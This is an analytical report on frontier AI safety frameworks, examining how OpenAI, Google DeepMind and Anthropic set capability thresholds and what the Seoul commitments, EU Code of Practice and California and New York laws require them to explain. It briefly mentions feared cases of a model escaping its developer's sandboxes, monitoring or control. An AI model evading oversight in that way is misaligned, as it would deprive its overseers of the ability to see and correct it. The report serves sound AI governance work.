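# Publishing the Reasons Behind Frontier AI Capability Thresholds

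## What a capability threshold is and what its rationale has to explain

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most serious dangers those models could create. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for, how it tests for them, and what it will do once a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and there were twelve by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. By then, California and the European Union had also begun to bring such documents into their rules.

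Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold rationale is the published explanation of why the threshold was set at that level. It covers the harm feared, the reasoning and evidence, the people consulted, and the doubts. Rationales are much rarer than thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues judged in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies had produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

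Developers could base thresholds on training compute or risk instead of capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, compares the three. A compute threshold counts the computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold gives a probability and a size of harm, which is what people care about, but frontier AI has no accident record from which to estimate either. Capability is the compromise, though the Forum acknowledges that it is only "an indirect proxy for risk". Thresholds therefore need rationales that show how a capability leads to harm.

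### OpenAI's "High" level for cyber

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (15 April 2025), tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", "including" by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Because "including" makes these two examples, a model could in principle reach High by another route.

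The Critical threshold is far more demanding. A model with tools would reach it if it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It would also reach it if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The April 2025 wording appears to be still in force, despite several announcements of change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, includes High as "Tier 2" in slightly altered words, but OpenAI (2026) said the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety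 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Yet on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still measured its new model Astra against the existing Critical level. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A capability threshold is one step in the reasoning from a feared harm to the protection that must be built against it. The rationale has to cover every step, because an early error carries through to the rest.

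OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For the High threshold in cyber, OpenAI's concern is that existing kinds of attack will become automated and more numerous, upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. It also warns that a model able to act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and the company would then lose sight of other risks.

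A rationale has to explain why a threshold addresses one harm and not another. OpenAI does this in part with five criteria for the fields it tracks: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company removed political persuasion from the framework on these grounds. The criteria do not establish how much cyber damage a High model would do. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that all cybercrime worldwide costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Damage in the hundreds of billions would be comparable to a large part of that total, and OpenAI gives no estimate alongside the threshold that connects a High model to a loss of that size. OpenAI's May 2026 document pairs nearly the same capability level with a much lower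 harm threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The company explains that the two documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophe differently. Even so, a capability level derived from one harm threshold would need a further argument to follow from the other.

The **risk tolerance** is the most risk a developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Aviation regulators state theirs as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The later document refers to "acceptable levels" and "safety margins" and reports that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but its passage on accepting risk contains no figure. A rationale has to state how much risk is too much and who decided that. Otherwise,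 a reader can tell that one company's threshold is stricter than another's but not whether either is strict enough.

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's ability could lead to harm, used to estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. OpenAI calls this a "threat model", and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, approves each one. In a cyberattack, for example, an attacker might get into a network by phishing or by exploiting a flaw, and would then have to succeed at every later stage. An AI model could raise the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage from a success. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm from these three quantities.

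At this link the reader wants to know who does the harm, at which step the model helps, and compared with what. The comparison is needed to judge uplift, the help a model gives a person towards a harmful goal beyond what other available tools already give. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Its cyber threshold specifies neither a baseline nor an attacker. The 2026 restatement does identify an attacker, since Tier 2 refers to uplift for "small organizations". That phrase may reflect a change in the risk model or only a clearer statement of the old one, and a published rationale would have let readers tell which.

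The rationale for a capability threshold has to explain why the line sits at its level and not higher or lower. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's cyber threshold might need to be lower. Both of the routes OpenAI describes for reaching it require automation, but models might "massively boost humans" well before they automate anything. A gang that works many times faster with a model's help could do great damage while a person still directs each attack. OpenAI could reply that its two routes are only examples and that such a boost would count as removing a bottleneck, but then the threshold would depend on a route OpenAI has not written down.

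The same critic also gives an argument for a higher threshold. The critic considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company serves a model through its own interface, because people would probably notice small misuse before large misuse and the company could withdraw the model. OpenAI's general definitions do not settle which argument is right. OpenAI defines High as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm and Critical as an unprecedented new route. These definitions rank the two levels but do not explain why the increase becomes significant at the point of automation.

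Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the harm that results, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and still fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold.

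No one can test directly whether a model "removes bottlenecks", so developers use tests that stand in for that ability. An evaluation cut-off is the test result that a developer treats as a sign that a model has reached or is near a capability threshold. OpenAI calls it an "indicative threshold" and fixes it in advance. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI lists capture-the-flag exercises (break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden token), the CVE-Bench tasks, and a cyber range (a simulated network). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

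A reader who sees a score of 76% needs to know why the test is a good measure of the ability named in the threshold, and why the cut-off is set where it is. OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them doesn't prove that it has. These two positions are in tension, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model falls short of the threshold if the score is only a lower bound. Anterola and colleagues consider a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network the best public proxy for autonomous hacking, but even that does not directly estimate success in real crime.

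**The safeguard.** At High in cyber, OpenAI requires tighter security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale use inside the company. In April 2025, it had no safeguards to specify for Critical and promised to halt further development until it did. The rationale has to explain why these measures, rather than weaker or stronger ones, would bring the risk back within tolerance. The critic quoted above approved of the direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". One would expect this when the tolerance is missing, because a safeguard then has no target to meet.

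Competitors' models complicate this link. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to existing risk, which includes the risk from those models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. A complete explanation of the safeguard has to cover this case too.

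### Defining, justifying and applying a threshold

OpenAI has written a good deal about its High threshold for cyber capability, but little of it explains why the threshold is set where it is. Much of it defines what the threshold covers. For example, when OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model might be High, it explained that the label covers, among other things, models that can develop working remote exploits for zero-days. The April 2025 text mentions zero-days only under Critical. The explanation helps a tester decide what to look for, but not whether that ability is the right point at which to require safeguards.

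Another large body of text applies the threshold by showing whether a given model is above or below it. In a system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI judged the model very capable in cybersecurity but not High. With GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it switched on the High safeguards as a precaution. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, and on 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had. None of these judgments includes a reason for setting either threshold where it is. A developer can test a model flawlessly against a badly placed threshold, and the report will look as rigorous as if the threshold were well placed.

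Justifying a threshold means arguing why it should be set where it is. As a hypothetical example, one could begin to justify OpenAI's High threshold in cyber by arguing that a shortage of skilled people limits criminal hacking, and that a model able to automate whole attacks would remove that limit, so attacks would multiply faster than defenders could repair their systems. A weaker model, on this argument, would leave the shortage in place. Outsiders could dispute each of these claims with evidence. OpenAI hints at a similar argument when it uses the word "bottlenecks", but it does not specify which bottlenecks it means or say who argued for the level. When describing its general process, it lists kinds of adviser, such as academic researchers, independent experts and the US government, but not what any of them advised on cyber.

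Justifying a threshold and applying it overlap in one case. If a company activates safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the effective threshold is somewhat lower than the written one. OpenAI presents this practice as an example of a safety margin. The width of that margin is part of the decision about where to set the threshold, so the rationale should explain it.

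### Why publish the reasons, and why hesitate

Published reasons let outsiders find errors, such as a gap between the harm a company fears and the ability it watches for. They also let readers compare companies. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complains that it makes weighty safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Published reasons also help readers notice when a standard weakens, for instance when a company drops a category of danger, as Anthropic did with cyber in February 2026 after an earlier version of its policy had left that threshold undecided.

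The most serious worry about publishing the reasons for a threshold is that a full risk model for an attack may contain an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. Printing a probability beside a threshold can also make the estimate look more certain than it is, and the Frontier Model Forum calls reliable risk estimation "a complex and imprecise task". Companies also fear losing flexibility. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds for this reason while the science is young, though this is more an argument against using numbers than against publishing reasons.

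## What laws, codes and commitments require developers to explain

A developer may write a threshold rationale because it finds one useful or because a commitment, code or law calls for it. The five most important texts are the commitments companies made at the time of the 2024 Seoul summit, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the European Union's Code of Practice, and the laws of California and New York. All five provide for thresholds, but they differ on whether a developer is required to explain why it chose a given level. The difference often depends on a single word, such as "how", "why" or "should".

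### The Seoul commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* is a set of voluntary promises that the UK government published on 21 May 2024 and last updated on 7 February 2025 to add signatories. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai, and METR counts four more since. Each promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France.

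Paragraph II contains the wording on thresholds, which AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces from a September 2024 copy. Signatories "will" set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates them, and will monitor how close a model is to breaching them. The wording on reasons is weaker. Signatories "should" supply "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" and specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They should also define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate.

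A developer can answer "how" by describing a procedure in which staff drafted threat models, a committee reviewed them, and management approved the result. OpenAI's account of its Safety Advisory Group describes such a procedure and contains no argument for the threshold's level. In the commitments, a threshold is the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, so on a stricter reading a company must also explain why it judged the risk intolerable there and tolerable just below. The wording allows either reading, and the commitments name no body to decide between them.

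The examples may be more useful to an outsider than the explanation. Suppose a company wrote that it would find it intolerable if a small criminal group with no specialists could use its model to disable a region's hospitals within a week. An outsider could then check whether the company's cyber threshold would catch a model with that ability, but would still not know whether a somewhat weaker model is safe enough.

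Paragraph VIII obliges signatories to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the framework. A company could satisfy this by stating that no outsider took part, or by listing the kinds of adviser involved without naming them. Paragraph VII allows signatories to withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree, but they should then share the detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Signatories also promise to publish any change to their approach, along with their reasons.

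The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and compliance is mixed. Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published policy. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not. Two of the ten, Naver and Cohere, published policies without capability thresholds. This alone does not break the commitments, because signatories may instead define thresholds by risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model.

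### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

After the Seoul summit, the Frontier Model Forum set out what a safety framework should contain in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The document draws on the Seoul commitments, members' own frameworks and expert input, and the Forum describes it as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". It is advice, and the Forum says other approaches may also meet the commitments.

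The brief is clearer than the commitments that developers should explain their choice of thresholds. The Forum recommends that a framework "provide a rationale for why these thresholds were chosen", so describing the procedure used to set them is not enough. The rationale should cover two kinds of threshold: the point at which a model's risks merit stronger safeguards, and the point at which the risks would be unacceptable without mitigation. The second is harder to justify, and a developer who gives one reason for both has probably justified only the first.

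The advice on outside input is looser. A framework should, "as appropriate", disclose how the firm received input from external experts or from other stakeholders such as home governments. Here the phrase qualifies the disclosure, whereas in the Seoul text it qualifies only the involvement of home governments. A firm could therefore consult experts without disclosing it. As in Seoul, a firm that does disclose input describes how it received it and need not name who gave it. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum recommends that the framework indicate how external actors took part in developing it, "if applicable".

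The brief ends with a table that a compliance team might well use as its checklist. The table's description of the component covers defining thresholds and explaining the rationale behind them, but the only sub-component listed is defining them. A team that ticked off the sub-components would produce thresholds without reasons and believe it had followed the brief. The Forum's recommendations on framework changes are also weaker than the Seoul signatories' commitments. The Forum recommends that firms describe how they update a framework and consider noting when they will publish revisions, but not that they explain the revisions.

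### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, by contrast, binding law backs a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced models. Following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance. The page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

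The relevant text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its term "systemic risk tier" is close to what this field calls a capability threshold, and its "systemic risk acceptance criteria" are the tests a company uses to decide whether a risk is low enough to go ahead.

Two measures of the Code require signatories to give reasons. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(a), a signatory's framework must include "a description and justification" of its acceptance criteria, expressly including the tiers and how the signatory uses them. Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though a signatory may add other metrics. At least one tier must be above what the model has already reached. Tiers are compulsory for the risks specified in an appendix to the Code, but for other systemic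 risks a signatory may use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. The signatory must then justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

This is the strongest duty in any of the five texts. If a tier is set too high, a model with unacceptable risks can fall below it, so a company can hardly show that its tiers keep risk acceptable without justifying where it set them. The Code also requires a safety margin, and the company must account for improvements to the model after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

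The weak point is the word "acceptable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to fix the criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near. But a company could decide to accept a one percent yearly chance of a major attack (an invented figure) and set its tier to match. It could derive the tier correctly from that tolerance without having any justification for the one percent.

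Measure 3.4 does not require numbers either. It accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could give a circular justification, saying that a tier is acceptable because risk below it is moderate and the company accepts moderate risk. The Code therefore does not require the figure that is missing from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the frameworks, has some grounds for rejecting a circular justification, because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and such a justification does little for that aim. It is unclear whether the Office would insist on a better one.

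METR's template framework for companies that follow the Code includes a sample tier for cyber offence, with a short justification that developers can adapt. A model reaches the tier if it can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations, at no more than the cost of human experts. The justification begins with the claim that such a model would "significantly reduce barriers" to sophisticated attacks. A developer who stopped at that sentence would have explained why the ability is worrying but not why the tier belongs at that level, since a model that matched a competent criminal gang would also reduce barriers.

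The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and their justification for that estimate must include its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Measure 4.1 does not explicitly require the same detail for the tiers themselves, though a developer could reasonably provide it.

The Code is weaker than the Seoul commitments on disclosing who was consulted. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(d), a framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders such as governments influences the decision to proceed with a model, but it need not describe who helped to set the tiers. Measure 3.1 mentions expert panels, interviews and community consultations only as examples of ways to gather information about a risk, so a signatory could set its tiers entirely in-house and still comply.

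Under the Code, a company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it under its own procedures. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, with passages removed to protect safeguards and commercial secrets. The Code lists what the published summary of a report on an individual model must include, but has no such list for the framework. A company could therefore write a full justification of its tiers for the AI Office, leave it out of the public version, and have a fair argument that it had complied with the Code's text.

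The AI Office also receives a Model Report before a company places a model on the market. The report contains a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, the results of the company's risk modelling, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. Most of this covers how the company applied its tiers to the model, not why it chose them. But a tier ought to be based on evidence from risk modelling, so the Office may learn more about a tier from these reports than from the framework.

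When a signatory updates its framework, it must add a changelog with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. Once it has a model on the market, it must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer suitable.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement actions, such as requests for information, access to models and recalls, were to begin a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must keep certain records for the AI Office to request, including the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, and the decision to put a tier at a given level is surely one of them. Since August 2026, the Office has therefore been able to ask a developer directly why it chose that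 level if its framework does not explain the choice.

Outsiders have a harder time finding out what the Commission has asked for since then. Article 78 of the AI Act covers the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office under the Code, and the Code's commitments do not oblige the Office or a signatory to publish a request. A developer could answer a pointed question about one of its tiers and change nothing in its public framework.

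### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, is a statute, so it applies to the companies it covers whether or not they sign up. It requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

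Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law does not fix their number, require them to be measurable, or require a reason for any level. A company that wrote that it derives its thresholds from threat models, and assesses them with a mixture of automated tests and expert review, would have described its approach. An attorney general might argue that an approach to "defining" a threshold has to include the grounds for it. However, the text does not state this requirement, and the same section uses "justification" elsewhere, which suggests that the legislature would have asked for reasons explicitly if it had wanted them here.

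California's law requires developers to give reasons for changes to their thresholds, but not for the original thresholds. Under subdivision (b)(2), a developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. A company can therefore publish a threshold without explanation, yet must explain itself if it later raises that threshold. Even then, it has to justify only the change, which is easier than justifying the new level. For example, it could write that the old threshold triggered safeguards for models that turned out to be harmless, without explaining why the new one is right. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the statute does not define "material modification", so a company may also conclude that a small rewording needs no justification.

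The statute does fix the harm that a threshold has to guard against, and this settles part of what a rationale would otherwise have to argue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

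- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that a person could find publicly in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is a simple version of the baseline needed to measure uplift.

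For cyber, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It appears to exclude attacks by human hackers who use a model only to work faster, the case that OpenAI's critic raised, however much damage they do. A developer whose cyber threshold begins at automation can therefore describe it to California without discussing those attacks.

The law requires little disclosure about outside advisers. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the report for each new model must summarise how much third-party evaluators were involved. Both requirements concern the testing of models, so a developer need not disclose whether anyone advised it on a threshold, or who they were.

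The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which might indirectly lead developers to give reasons. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving a rationale, and it describes this advice as a preliminary consensus of the leading firms. A regulator could ask a Forum member how it has incorporated the advice. However, the developer only has to describe its approach, and a preliminary consensus may not count as an industry consensus.

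The penalty is a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a document that the law requires, which would include the justification for a material change. It can also be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. These last two provisions may discourage a company from explaining its thresholds, because someone could later call a published reason misleading, and the reason may make a vague threshold more precise and so harder to comply with. A company avoids both risks if it doesn't explain why it chose a particular level. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a candid rationale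 that includes the company's doubts should be fairly safe, though a cautious legal department may still prefer to leave it out.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version used a computing test to determine which large developers it covered, and had much higher fines. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the amendment as a move towards the Californian statute, with the same revenue test of $500 million.

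The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has its threshold clause in section 1421(1)(b), as worded in Assembly Bill 9449, the companion of the Senate bill that Hochul signed. The clause matches California's almost word for word, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" defining and assessing its thresholds, where California's has only "describes" and "approaches". The extra words should rule out the barest answers, such as a statement only that the company consults threat models. But a company could still describe its procedure in detail, listing the meetings held, the kinds of document reviewed and the order of approvals, without giving any argument for the level it chose.

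New York also copies the rule that developers must publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and the ban on misleading statements with its exemption for good faith. The Act does not require developers to identify the people they consulted on their thresholds. Both states allow redactions, which a company must describe and justify, and neither requires the kind of audit that Illinois's SB 315 does.

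New York may differ in how it administers its law. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and Pozza and colleagues note that the office has rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to the content of frameworks, the office could define "in detail" to include the reasons for a level. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years. The items listed in the Act concern ownership, addresses and contacts, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could ask for more. From January 2028 the office will publish an annual report in which it can recommend updates to the law.

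The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

### Where a developer can comply without justifying a level

Suppose a developer publishes only the following about its cyber threshold. A model crosses the threshold when it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer's safety committee chose this level after reviewing threat models and hearing from outside specialists, and the developer tests each new model on simulated networks.

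The statement probably complies with California's threshold clause. In New York, the company might have to add detail about what the committee did. Under the Seoul commitments, the company has explained how it decided and mentioned outside input, but it still has to give examples of intolerable situations. The main thing missing under the Frontier Model Forum's brief is the committee's reason for choosing that level. The statement would also fall short in the framework that a signatory sends to the AI Office, because it describes a tier without justifying it, but it might be enough for the summary that the signatory publishes.

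A developer subject to both the European and the American rules could therefore give its reasons only in the unredacted document for the AI Office and publish just the thresholds themselves, quite possibly without breaking any binding rule. The public would see a reason only when the company made a material change. Only the Seoul commitments and the Forum's brief call for a public explanation from the start, and neither carries a sanction.

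| Instrument and version | Binding force | What the developer must explain | To whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024, with signatories added by 7 February 2025 | Voluntary promise | How it decided on its thresholds, with examples of intolerable situations (both "should"); how outsiders take part, if at all; reasons for later changes | The public, with withheld detail going to trusted actors such as home governments | None in the text |
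| Frontier Model Forum brief on framework components, written after the Seoul summit | Industry advice | Why it chose its thresholds; outside input "as appropriate" | Readers of the framework | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, 10 July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, as a way of meeting binding duties in the AI Act | Justification of its risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and of how using them keeps risk acceptable; how and why it made each update | The AI Office, unredacted; the public, in summary and only where necessary | Under the AI Act: information requests, access to models and recalls from 2 August 2026, and fines under Article 101 |
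| California SB 53, approved 29 September 2025 | Statute | How it approaches defining and assessing thresholds; a justification for material changes only, within 30 days | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, final version signed 27 March 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Statute | In detail, how it handles defining and assessing thresholds; a justification for material changes only, within 30 days | The public | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

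## What developers have published about how they chose their levels

Only voluntary documents call for a developer to explain a threshold publicly when it first sets one, so most published reasons are ones the company chose to give. Companies write a good deal about which dangers they watch for and how they will respond, but less about why they set a threshold at a particular level. They rarely identify anyone who advised them.

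The frameworks date from February 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, and the company's overview page, *Frontier safety*, listed nothing newer in late July. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and its governance framework in May 2026. The Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks on METR's December 2025 list date from February 2025, and xAI's dates from August 2025.

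### Which dangers the companies cover

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. It sets High and Critical levels for a danger only if the danger meets all five of its criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A danger that is severe, plausible and new but hard to measure therefore does not qualify, though OpenAI can place it among its Research Categories, which are areas it does not yet understand well enough to track. In its announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was aiming for "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

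Measurability is the most debatable of the five criteria. A company can't apply a threshold without some way to tell whether a model has reached it, which is a fair reason for the criterion. But it means that whether a risk is covered depends on how well it can be tested as well as how dangerous it is. A severe risk that nobody can yet measure is left out of the part of the framework with safeguards, although not knowing much about a severe risk is usually a reason for more caution.

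Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger close to the political persuasion that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI's choice avoids a line that nobody can apply consistently, while Google DeepMind's staff have something to test against as the research catches up. The threshold covers a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind calls research on the subject "nascent" and the threshold "exploratory", warning readers not to rely on it too heavily.

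For its other areas, Google DeepMind gives the general reason that "early research" suggested severe risks were most likely to arise in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. It does not cite the research. It gives a more specific reason for requiring no further measures at its misuse thresholds against employees who might misuse a model, which is that it judges background checks and access restrictions to be enough. An outsider who thinks background checks are weak can therefore dispute that claim directly. Google DeepMind's security measures do address employees who might steal a model.

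Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The last could in principle include energy, robotics or weapons research, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, for two reasons. First, AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. Second, faster progress in AI could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly. The first reason is partly convenience, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting it.

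Anthropic's current policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no argument there for leaving them out, only a general wish to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". It promises to set out its criteria for choosing threats in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The companies also define the same danger differently. Google DeepMind's weapons domain includes radiological and nuclear threats, while OpenAI's tracked category and Anthropic's current thresholds cover only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's criteria explain a little of this difference, because nuclear weapons must have failed at least one of its five stated tests.

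### How Google DeepMind derives a level

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its stated method for setting them is to identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define each level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so". If the company carries out this method well, the level is justified because a model below it lacks something that every known path requires.

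However, the published levels do not show the result of this method. The cyber threshold is still defined by an amount of harm, "at severe scale", whereas a minimal set of capabilities would list things the model can do, such as finding a flaw, gaining entry and moving through a network undetected. Google DeepMind may well have such a list internally, since it says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain, but a reader of the framework cannot check whether the set is minimal or whether the company missed a path to harm.

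"Severe" isn't defined either, in the text or in the glossary. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe, and it also leaves that word undefined. The company's obligations depend on which word applies, but it gives no number of deaths or dollars to separate them. A footnote does define additional harm, as harm beyond a world without generative AI. OpenAI compares novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, assumes a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline matters because a new model adds less when compared with a later one, and none of the three companies gives reasons for its choice.

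Google DeepMind (2025) gave a different sort of reason in a blog post, explaining that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". By this reasoning, the position of a critical level depends partly on the response attached to it, because a company that wants to reserve its strictest measures for a few cases has to set the level high. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels cover some of the range below. This is a sensible way to organise safeguards, but it could also raise a critical level for reasons unrelated to danger.

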